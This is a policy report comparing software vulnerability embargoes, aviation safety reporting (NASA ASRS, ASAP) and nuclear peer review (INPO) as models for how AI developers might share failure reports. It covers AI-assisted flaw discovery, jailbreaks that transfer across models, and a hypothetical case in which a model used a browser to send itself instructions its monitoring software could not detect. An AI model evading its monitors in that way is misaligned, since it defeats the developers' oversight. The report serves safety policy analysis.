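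Arora and colleagues (2010) studied how long software makers took to release patches and found that disclosing a flaw makes them release patches sooner. This supports deadlines only indirectly, because a deadline is meant to work through the threat of disclosure, before the flaw becomes public.

Project Zero's record suggests that the threat of publication works. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws it counted before the deadline, including any grace period. One maker's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures come from the team itself and have no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers prioritize its reports over reports without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying work on other researchers' reports.

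The Zero Day Initiative buys software flaws from researchers, reports them to the makers and allows 120 days for a fix. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's role in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 of the initiative's advisories and found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Makers seem to take about as long as they are given. Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and has since become somewhat faster, but a browser that updates itself is easier to fix than most software.

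One objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it rarely has to publish one, and that a fix usually follows soon after. It also argues that an attacker has to combine the typical flaw with others and do a lot more work before it is useful, and that anyone capable of that could probably have found another way in. This defence was reasonable when the team made it, but it depends on unfixed flaws being few and on attacks taking a lot of work to build.

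### Spectre and Meltdown

Project Zero extended its deadline for only ten of 2,103 flaws. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in the design of computer processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses what a program will do next and starts the work early. A malicious program could use traces of this early work to read passwords and other data it should not have been able to see. Nobody could replace the world's processors, so the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to work around the flaws in software.

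Google told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers later learned of them too. Companies were more likely to be told if they were large or if their help was essential. Many smaller cloud companies that rented out computers with the same chips had no warning, and neither did the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws from the news.

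The companies had agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them making a large and unusually hurried change to how the kernel separates its memory from that of ordinary programs. By 2 January journalists had worked out roughly what the change was for, and the companies published the next day. Nobody had to break the agreement for the secret to get out, because urgent repairs are especially hard to make in public without explaining why.

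In cases like this one, an organiser who tells more people lets them start work sooner but makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally refuses when affected organisations ask for its reports in advance. It says that sharing under embargo has led to more leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The rule also applies to its own employer, Google, whose product teams don't normally see reports about other companies' software before the public does. This matters because Google competes with many of those companies. CERT/CC shares more widely, and may tell trusted experts, operators of critical infrastructure and makers whose products aren't affected.

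A short limit doesn't solve the problem either. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023), the list's pseudonymous founder, acknowledged that 14 days might not be enough for processor flaws of this kind. The list had avoided the difficulty largely through luck, because people had almost never reported such flaws to it, and never with more than 14 days left in the embargo.

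### The chance that someone else finds it

An embargo can also fail without a leak if someone outside the group independently rediscovers the flaw. If outsiders rediscover a fraction r of secret flaws each year, the chance that a given flaw stays secret for t years is (1 − r)^t.

Two American studies from 2017 give a range for r, the yearly rate at which someone else finds a secret flaw, before AI models were good at finding them. RAND, a research institute, estimated 5.7% for flaws that a private group had kept for its own use. Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated up to 20% for flaws that researchers had reported to software makers. During a 90-day embargo, someone else would find 1.4% of the flaws at the lower rate and 5.4% at the higher one. Over 216 days, the length of the Spectre and Meltdown embargo, the figures are 3.4% and 12%.

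At those rates, a 90-day embargo was a reasonable risk. Out of a hundred flaws, outsiders would find between one and five before the deadline, and only some of those outsiders would be attackers.

The formula wrongly treats every flaw as equally hard to find. Several people may spot a simple mistake in a popular program within a week, while an obscure one may go unnoticed for twenty years. An average rate therefore understates the danger for the flaws that are easiest to find, and a researcher who has just found a flaw can't easily tell whether it is one of these.

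### How AI has changed the odds

By the spring of 2026, developers of widely used software were seeing flaws rediscovered much more often. Samba is free software that lets different kinds of computers share files. Bagnall (2026), one of its developers, estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that about a third of its valid security flaws had been reported more than once. A colleague at Red Hat, which makes a Linux distribution, had seen separate groups using AI report the same flaw during the embargo. Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that duplicate reports for the Linux kernel were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

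If outsiders found a third of secret flaws within 90 days, the annual rate r would be about 81%. Bagnall gave no period, so this is only an illustration. At that rate, outsiders would find about 13% of the flaws during a 30-day embargo. An embargo could last only 12 days if the risk were to stay at 5.4%, the risk for a 90-day embargo under the older, higher estimate.

A constant rate is probably also the wrong model now. When a better AI model comes out, many researchers can point it at the same code in the same week. The Linux kernel's developers have found that several people often report the same AI-discovered flaw on the same day. A 2026 version of the kernel's *Security bugs* page therefore tells reporters to treat any flaw they found with AI's help as already public, but not to publish how to trigger it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, considers handling such flaws privately "a waste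 of time for everybody involved", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

Duplicate reports show that honest researchers are finding the same flaws, but not how often attackers find them too. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) gives figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery, and 14 of them (1.3%) had a confirmed attack, about the same share as for flaws in general. Some attacks go unnoticed, but there is no sign yet that criminals are exploiting AI-found flaws on a scale that matches how many are being found.

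The evidence conflicts on whether attackers are exploiting disclosed flaws sooner. Joos reports that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year, whereas *SoK* found no noticeable change. Neither result measures how many attackers find a flaw while it is still secret, which matters most for an embargo.

### Shorter deadlines and longer queues

In November 2026 two of the most prolific finders of flaws announced shorter embargoes. Project Zero, one of the two, now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not there is a fix, and no longer adds 30 days for users to install the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) set out further cuts, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the extra 30 days had mostly given users a false sense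 of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

Makers persuaded Project Zero to shorten its deadline gradually. They worried mainly that it would otherwise publish many unfixed flaws while they were still learning to work faster. They also warned that a very short deadline could lead them to fix minor flaws before worse ones reported by somebody else, and that makers who saw no chance of meeting it might stop trying.

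From January 2027, Anthropic, which uses its models to search for flaws in free software, will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90 for both. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives as one reason that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply.

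Many of the people who have to write the fixes are already struggling. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 free software projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. That share will rise because some of the reports were recent. The Linux kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week and now receives five to ten a day.

AI isn't the only cause of the backlog. *SoK* found that outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of flaws reported to them in bulk, even before language models could find flaws. Chrome, which has paid staff to fix flaws, has fixed reports that credit an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, faster than it fixed other outside reports. A 30-day deadline is therefore realistic for a company like Google but perhaps impossible to meet for two volunteers who maintain popular free software.

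Short deadlines also weaken Project Zero's old defence of publishing unfixed flaws. More flaws will probably remain unfixed when their deadlines expire, and AI has made attacks easier to build. The case for publication now rests mainly on the belief that attackers will soon find the flaws anyway. That may be true of flaws that are easy to find, but publication could still alert attackers to harder ones they would otherwise have missed.

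Anthropic was slow to enforce its own 90-day limit. It acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the limit without publication, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. This was considerate towards volunteers and their users, but software makers will take a deadline less seriously if they expect an extension.

Bagnall distinguishes keeping a flaw secret from coordinating its repair. If many people can find the flaw, secrecy before the repair is worth less. But if anybody can turn a published fix into an attack within hours, it is more important for every affected product to get the fix at the same time. That is a reason to prefer a short embargo that starts when the fix is ready, as the Linux kernel's does, over a long one that starts when the flaw is reported.

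Frequent rediscovery also leads to disputes about who found a flaw first. VulnCheck pointed out that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed one of the flaws in Anthropic's records well before Anthropic reported it. To establish what it knew and when, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short string of characters that a program computes from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can check that it produces the same hash.

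Frontier developers that share research could use the same technique against false claims of independent discovery, which are possible under FS-ISAC's rules. A developer that had published a hash of its idea before receiving a rival's version could prove that it already had the idea. However, the hash has to be public at the time. Some dates in Anthropic's list come from the company's own records and are earlier than the hash's first appearance, so outsiders have to trust the company on those.

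### HAWK, an embargoed research result

Most of the flaws discussed so far are mistakes in code. A disclosure in July 2026 is a closer precedent for research because it concerned a piece of mathematics, the digital signature method HAWK. Digital signatures prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers, including researchers at Leiden University, intended it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a US government competition to choose such methods.

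Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a non-specialist researcher. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

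Anthropic told the designers in June and published the result on 28 July, so the embargo lasted between four and eight weeks. It posted the result to the competition's public mailing list at the same time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that American government and industry partners received advance copies. As with Spectre and Meltdown, a select group learned of the flaw before everyone else, but the early notice gave them little advantage because nobody was using HAWK yet.

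Anyone could confirm the attack by running it and seeing whether it recovered the key. Other research results can take longer to check. The same model took about a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. An embargo on research may have to cover the time spent checking too, which gives rivals with similar models longer to find the same result.

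HAWK's designers never fixed it. Doubling its key size would have restored the intended security, but small keys were much of its appeal. They withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The embargo could end safely without a fix because nobody used HAWK, so withdrawing it protected people as well as repairing it would have.

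Anthropic raises the harder question of what to do if a model breaks a cipher that people rely on. Replacing a cipher can take years, and the HAWK attack suggests that anyone with a good enough model and $100,000 could find such a break.

### Flaws that several AI models share

A flaw in one company's AI model often affects other companies' models. For instance, a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, may work on competing developers' models too. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 paper by 34 authors on how to handle such cases. They argue that many researchers who find flaws don't report them, and that others tell only one of the affected developers. Companies often provide only an email address for reporting flaws, and their programmes for rewarding reports tend to cover security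 but not safety.

One proposal is a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. The form would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and state which of the developer's policies it violates. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the form would also record how often the bad answer appears. A Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass the report to everyone who needs it, including developers, suppliers of training data and sites that host models. Its role would be much like that of CERT/CC, but in a field where several organizations contribute to most flaws.

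This would help with flaws that researchers report to only one company. It would also raise the same difficulties as Spectre and Meltdown, since the centre would have to decide which developers to tell and how long to wait for the slowest. If one developer blocks a jailbreak early, users who trade jailbreaks may notice that it has stopped working and try it on other developers' models.

When an AI model runs on its developer's own computers, a fix protects every user at once, so the embargo doesn't have to allow weeks for installation, as it does for most software. Attackers can test the fix's effects but usually can't read it. Developers don't have these advantages with models that people can download. Old copies stay in use and nobody can force their owners to replace them, so no embargo would be long enough for every copy to be fixed.

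It is also harder to say when an AI flaw is fixed. A software maker can often correct the faulty line of code. An AI developer that retrains its model or adds a filter may reduce a jailbreak's success rate from one attempt in two to one in fifty, and slightly different wording may restore the original rate. Software makers and researchers already argue about what counts as a fix, which is partly why Project Zero stopped making its timetable depend on one. A set date avoids that argument, but it is safe only if the repair has made the secret much less useful to an attacker by then. Developers can hope to achieve this with a jailbreak, but no later release would make a steerability method useless to a censor.

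## Getting people to report their own mistakes: anonymity and immunity in aviation

A pilot who reports flying at the wrong height admits to breaking a rule and could be temporarily barred from flying, whereas a researcher who reports a flaw in somebody else's software usually gets credit for it. Even so, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent more than two million reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

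### Why pilots report to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous procedure and narrowly missed a mountain. United quickly warned its own pilots, but other airlines heard nothing, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. About six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

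It is unclear whether United also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the warning stayed inside the company, but an older NASA newsletter reports that the FAA knew. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes Linda Connell of ASRS as saying that the FAA didn't know what to do with the information. If so, the industry had no way to pass on a warning even when somebody was willing to give one.

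The FAA set up its own reporting scheme in the spring of 1975. The circular announcing it, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), acknowledged that people might keep quiet for fear of punishment and offered to waive disciplinary action if anyone involved in an incident reported it within five days, with exceptions for accidents, crimes and recklessness. This was generous, because one person's report protected everybody involved. But the reports went to the FAA itself, which promised anonymity only on request and only as far as the law allowed.

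After six months the scheme had received no reports, according to AOPA. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive reports and suggested NASA instead. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976, according to the system's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. The FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, but NASA runs the system and has no power to punish anyone. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as explaining that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the scheme.

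NASA received an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days. The contrast suggests that generous immunity achieves little if the people who could punish the reporter also receive the reports. But the handover wasn't the only change, because the FAA also involved the industry early in designing the new system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count this among the reasons for the system's success.

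### From the form to the database

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While flying in California, Accascina briefly entered a corner of the restricted airspace around a major airport. A controller had said to stay out, but another radio call blocked part of the message and Accascina heard a clearance to enter. The mistake had no consequences, but the same misunderstanding could have put another pilot in front of an airliner.

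A pilot in this position fills in a form, online or on paper. The identification strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details. NASA stamps the form with the date it arrives, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They first look for crimes and accidents, because NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the name still attached. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert, without the name, to whoever can fix it.

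The analysts also group reports of the same event and choose some reports for closer study. They may phone the pilot to ask what a controller said or how tired the crew was. NASA then sends the identification strip back to the pilot and keeps no copy. It removes anything else that could show who was involved, including company names (NASA, 2021). After another check, the report goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original.

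If the FAA learns of the mistake from a controller, the pilot can use the returned strip to prove that they reported it on time, but NASA has no record that could identify the pilot. The system is therefore confidential while the analysts still have questions, and anonymous afterwards. An anonymous tip line would protect the pilot from the start, but the analysts couldn't phone the pilot to ask what the garbled radio call had sounded like.

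ASRS has no authority to correct problems, but it can alert those who do. In 2023 it told Los Angeles airport that pilots were having trouble with the markings on a taxiway. The airport replied that the markings met the standard, but agreed to repaint a large "X" in a bigger size and move it. From 1976 to the end of 2023 NASA sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Most reports are useful less directly, as material for the newsletter, for training and for anyone who searches the database.

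### What the immunity covers

Pilots have two protections. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use an ASRS report as evidence against them, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of the violation in some other way, and in that case it waives the fine or the suspension of the pilot's licence under four conditions, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out:

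- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed a violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record a finding that the pilot broke the rules. That finding counts as a violation for the next five years, so a pilot can in effect use the waiver only once in that time. But pilots can send as many reports as they like, and the FAA is not allowed to use any of them as evidence. Air traffic controllers have a separate scheme.

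These terms reward people for reporting honest mistakes without excusing carelessness. But a pilot whose mistake caused an accident gets no protection for reporting it to ASRS, even though that pilot may have the most to explain. Official accident investigators have to find out what happened instead.

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day. The FAA, which sponsors the system, says nobody has breached its confidentiality since NASA took charge. The claim is not independent, but it is plausible because NASA keeps names only briefly, so a single theft or careless disclosure could expose only a small fraction of the people who have ever reported.

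### Airline programmes and pooled flight data

A pilot can also report to the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) at their airline. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes ASAP as a variation on NASA's own model, but in ASAP the regulator helps review the reports. A committee of the airline, the union and the FAA reads each report and decides whether to accept it. The pilot must have reported promptly and in enough detail. The committee rejects reports of gross negligence, apparent crimes, drug or alcohol abuse and deliberate falsehood. Neither the airline nor the FAA can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline.

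The committee can get problems fixed, for instance by having the airline change its training, whereas NASA can only write to people. But pilots have to trust their employer and the regulator with their mistakes. The union's seat on the committee presumably makes that easier. A related programme matches pilots' reports with controllers' reports of the same event, so each side can learn what the other saw.

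The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which began in 2007, pools companies' safety reports and the data their aircraft record in flight. MITRE, a non-profit contractor, removes identifying details and combines the data with radar tracks and weather records. An airline can compare its record with the industry's but can't look up a competitor's. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

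| | ASRS | ASAP | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | NASA | A committee of the airline, the union and the FAA | MITRE, under FAA oversight |
| What they receive | Personal accounts | Personal accounts | Members' reports and flight data |
| What protects the source | NASA gives up the name | A promise not to discipline | MITRE pools members' data |
| Who can see the results | Anyone | Mainly the airline and its committee | Members, as totals |

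Even the government's accident investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), have limited access to ASIAS. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes a 2012 agreement that lets the NTSB request information only about particular airline accidents. The ASIAS board has to approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from the data. Companies probably contribute more on these terms, but investigators can't use the data to look for hazards before an accident.

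### Why reports can't give a rate

The number of reports depends on how many events occur and what fraction of them people report. A rise from 100 reports to 200 may mean that events became twice as common, or that a poster reminded crews to report them. Analysts can't tell which from the reports alone.

In 2020, for example, ASRS received 39% fewer reports than in 2019. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the average flight had become safer. Immunity probably also skews which mistakes get reported, since pilots have the strongest reason to report those that someone else may have noticed.

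Investigators can sometimes estimate what share of events is reported by comparing the reports with an independent record. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Near misses leave no animal remains, so it is much harder to check how many are reported.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that even a helicopter flying over the river's eastern shore at the route's recommended maximum height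 would pass only about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane.

Pilots had been reporting close calls there for years. The ASRS database held 33 reports of close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport, going back to 1988. In the latest, from April 2024, an airline pilot described a collision warning about a helicopter some 300 feet below. The controllers had not mentioned the helicopter, and the pilot asked for better separation between aeroplanes and helicopters. Airline pilots also filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024.

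Those 85 were among 16,116 ASAP reports about the airport, so an analyst would have had to pick out one in every 190. They also covered only some of what was happening. Pilots filed about 18 such reports a year, while radar showed about 65 occasions a year when an airliner and a helicopter came within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The two sets cover different periods and may not describe the same events, so their ratio is not a reliable reporting rate.

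The Army's database held no near misses at all from the area, even though military flights made up 79% of the helicopter traffic on the routes around the airport in the 13 months up to the accident. Anyone who relied on those records would have thought the routes were safe. The helicopter crews may often have been unaware of a close call, because an airliner's collision-avoidance system warns its own pilots but not the crew of a helicopter without such a system. When one civilian helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off warnings in airliners, it changed its procedures.

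Automatically collected data can mislead too. Collision-avoidance systems ordered pilots to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near this airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But during a descent the systems give no such orders below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. The FAA's monitoring also combined all the traffic at each airport, which hid the danger posed by helicopters. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and that early estimates of how many had occurred conflicted with later ones.

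Better statistics might not have helped, because controllers had already warned the FAA explicitly. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of the airport's own controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They later asked for warning marks on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that such marks were for hazards on the ground. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations as part of the accident's probable cause.

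More reports would therefore probably not have prevented this collision. People had already described the hazard, but nobody with authority over the route was required to respond. The NTSB now wants the FAA to keep a public database of close encounters and to promptly notify everyone involved in one, while the details can still be traced. The second request shows a drawback of removing names from reports. Anonymous reports can reveal a trend, but a helicopter company can't correct its crews until somebody tells it they were involved.

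### From pilots to AI developers

Wei and Heim compared how nine American industries report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified the systems by features such as who reports, who receives the reports, whether the law requires them and who knows the reporter's name. The results support the Frontier Model Forum's case for keeping near-miss reports voluntary. Few systems succeed both in helping people learn from incidents and in holding people responsible, so regulators tend to require reports of serious harm, while near misses usually go through voluntary systems.

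Wei and Heim call NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the gold standard for voluntary reporting, but doubt that it would suit AI, partly because few companies joined when the railways copied it. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part in the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA is the trusted recipient of reports in both systems, but the railway scheme needed companies to join, whereas pilots can report to ASRS without their airline's agreement. Wei and Heim's conclusion that the model has not succeeded elsewhere is too sweeping. It seems easier to transfer to aviation in other countries than to other industries, since NASA lists similar aviation systems in Britain, Canada and other countries.

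AI developers, as competitors, have also been reluctant to disclose technical details that others would need to learn from a failure. Their staff have almost no unions, so nobody could easily fill the union's seat on an ASAP committee. Wei and Heim add that if an AI regulator worked as closely with developers as the FAA does with airlines, it might look like regulatory capture.

Immunity itself may be worth less to an AI developer than to a pilot. In a reply to Accascina's article, a reader named Justin Philip Flores pointed out that controllers can see a pilot's mistake on radar whether or not the pilot reports it. The public often learns of an AI developer's failure only if the developer discloses it. Suppose a violation would cost a pilot $5,000 and the FAA has a 30% chance of discovering it. Immunity is then worth $1,500 to the pilot, which easily justifies spending an hour on a form.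 If the chance of discovery were 2%, immunity would be worth only $100.

The Hugging Face break-in was more like the pilot's case, because the victim noticed it. But if a model got around its restrictions inside its developer's own network, there might be no outside witness, and the developer would then face almost no risk of punishment unless it reported the incident. Immunity would encourage more reports if an outsider could also inspect the developer's records, because staying silent would then carry a risk of punishment.

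Lawsuits may be a bigger worry than regulators. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* notes that most aviation incidents create no liability, so fear of legal or financial consequences usually doesn't stop people from reporting. The same should be true of a near miss in an AI laboratory that harmed nobody, but it would not be true of an incident that damaged a customer's systems. A waiver like the FAA's would not protect against a lawsuit over that damage, because it covers only the regulator's own penalties.

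### One developer in six

ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous because there are so many other pilots. The report from April 2024 names the airport, the runway and the crew's position on the approach, and the database gives the month. Many flights would fit these details, since airliners made about 24,000 landings and take-offs at the airport in an average month. Someone with the radar records could probably identify the flight, but the FAA has promised not to seek information that would reveal who was involved.

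Anonymity would be harder to preserve in a scheme where companies report, because each report would have far fewer possible sources. Suppose that six frontier developers share failure reports through an intermediary that removes their names. One report describes a model that, during a test, used a web browser to send itself instructions that its monitoring software could not detect. The report also mentions that the developer trained the model on chips of its own design and postponed a release planned for the spring. This example is invented, but industry news often covers chip design and release delays, so readers could use such details to identify the developer.

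| Detail in the report | Developers that match it | Developers that match every detail so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model on its own chips | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Was testing a model that can use a browser | B, C, E | B, C |
| Postponed a spring release | B, F | B |

Three ordinary details are enough to identify B. If only B and E had been testing models that can use browsers, the first two would have been enough. Each of the other members also knows that it didn't send the report, so it starts with five possible senders instead of six.

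Information theory measures this difference in bits. A yes-or-no detail that fits half of a group provides one bit, and singling out one member of a group of n takes log₂ n bits. Singling out one of six developers takes 2.6 bits, so three such details are usually enough. For one of 100,000 pilots, it takes 16.6 bits, or 17 details. These figures are only a rough guide, because real details overlap and some fit far fewer than half the group, but an editor can clearly leave many more details in a pilot's report than in a developer's.

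The intermediary could delete all three details, but another developer would want to know that the model had been using a browser, so that it knew where to look in its own systems. The chips and the delayed release are less useful and could be removed. The report could then have come from B, C or E, and a one-in-three suspicion might still be enough to embarrass B if the report reached a journalist.

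The intermediary could reduce the problem by waiting until two or three developers had reported similar failures and describing them together, though this would delay the warning. It could also admit more members, such as smaller developers, outside testers and companies that use the models. With 60 members, identifying one would take 5.9 bits, or about six details instead of three. Members could also promise not to try to work out who sent a report, as the FAA has done, but it would be hard to catch a company that merely guessed.

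The intermediary could also publish advice without the story behind it. Accascina recommends keeping individual reports confidential and making the lessons public, with narrow and temporary exceptions, and criticises SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange), a draft AI scheme modelled on ASRS, for having no public body in NASA's role. "Check whether your monitor can see everything the model types into a browser" would help any developer and identify none. Readers would have to take the advice on trust, however, because they couldn't see how serious the failure was or whether its circumstances resembled their own. Advice about a jailbreak might also help attackers, which is rarely a concern when an airport repaints a taxiway. (Anonymity raises other problems for a safety method, whose inventors may want credit for it.)

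### Reports from employees

A different approach, modelled on ASRS, is to take reports from the people who work at AI developers as well as from the companies. An engineer may know about a failed test that was never reported to the executives who would decide whether to tell a competitor. Wei and Heim favour collecting reports from many kinds of people when knowledge is scattered. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. In the study of wildlife collisions, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had also submitted.

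Employees can also report problems that managers would rather not hear about. A former quality specialist at the Washington airport's control tower, whose job had been to look for safety problems in its data, told the NTSB that managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because these made the tower look bad. The specialist also described retaliation for raising concerns. This is one person's account, but the NTSB's investigators also found that staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. Their employer was the FAA, which had written the rules that protect pilots who report.

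Having thousands of possible reporters instead of six would help less than it seems to, because a report about an unreleased model may describe an experiment that only a dozen people worked on. Their manager could identify the author from the same sort of details that identified developer B. Wei and Heim found that fear of identification and reprisal is one of the main reasons people don't report, and that this fear persists even when a system is anonymous.

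The FAA's waiver protects a pilot from the regulator, but an engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear being fired, or sued for revealing trade secrets. Protection for the engineer would have to bind the employer, through a contract or a law. Employers will sometimes agree to this. Under ASAP, airlines give up the right to discipline pilots over accepted reports. But a union takes part in those agreements, and they cover the pilots' own mistakes, whereas an AI engineer may be reporting a deliberate company decision.

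Companies would still need to file their own reports, because an employee who saw one strange test result may not know what caused it and can't hand over the full logs. An intermediary could check employees' reports against the company's, as happens with ASAP and ASRS when a pilot's report goes to both. If it received three accounts of a failure from a developer's staff and none from the developer, it could ask why. NASA's analysts can already phone pilots with questions, but they have no power to make an airline respond.

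## Making members comply: peer review and sanctions in nuclear power

American nuclear operators have given INPO, their own inspection body, more power over them than NASA has over airlines. INPO shares each plant's grade with the heads of the other companies and returns to check whether the plant has fixed its problems.

### Why the utilities wanted an inspector

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and two months later, in December, the utilities founded INPO. Little in their past suggested that they would cooperate. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter from the report of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, reports that officials later described each utility of the 1970s as an "independent barony".

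The accident gave the utilities a reason to care about each other's plants. A second meltdown anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country, so even a company with excellent plants could be ruined by a badly run plant elsewhere. Since INPO was founded, every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member.

The utilities' chief executives sit on INPO's board and so oversee their own inspector, but they also gave INPO the authority to press any one of them to change. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial.

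That money does buy expertise. INPO spends about $110 million a year and matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies can rarely do. Member companies lend it about a third of its technical staff, for 18 to 24 months at a time. They also expected to send 650 people on shorter assignments in 2025, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, is the federal regulator. INPO wrote the part of the report that describes INPO.)

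### An evaluation, from the site visit to the grade

A full evaluation takes five or six weeks. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a team of about 20. A third are INPO's permanent inspectors, a third are on long loans from the industry, and the rest are "peers" from other companies who join for this one visit. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. They watch people at work, including a startup or shutdown if one is due, and see how the control-room crew handles simulated emergencies. They compare all this with INPO's written standards, which often demand more than the law does.

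After another week or two of writing and review, INPO gives the company's chief executive a confidential report and a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5. The team also passes on impressions it can't fully document, so the company can act before a problem shows up in the plant's results. The company has to say how it will address each weakness, and the next team checks whether the changes worked.

Since 2021 INPO has concentrated its effort on weaker plants. It still visits each plant about every two years, but full peer reviews under World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) rules now alternate with smaller visits by a basic team of four. Between visits, INPO's staff monitor each plant's data for signs of decline.

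The other chief executives also learn the grade, because INPO's president shows them every plant's grade in a private room at the annual INPO conference. There were 26 chief executives in 2011. About 40% of plants had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and nearly all the others had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulated only the executives whose plants had a 1.

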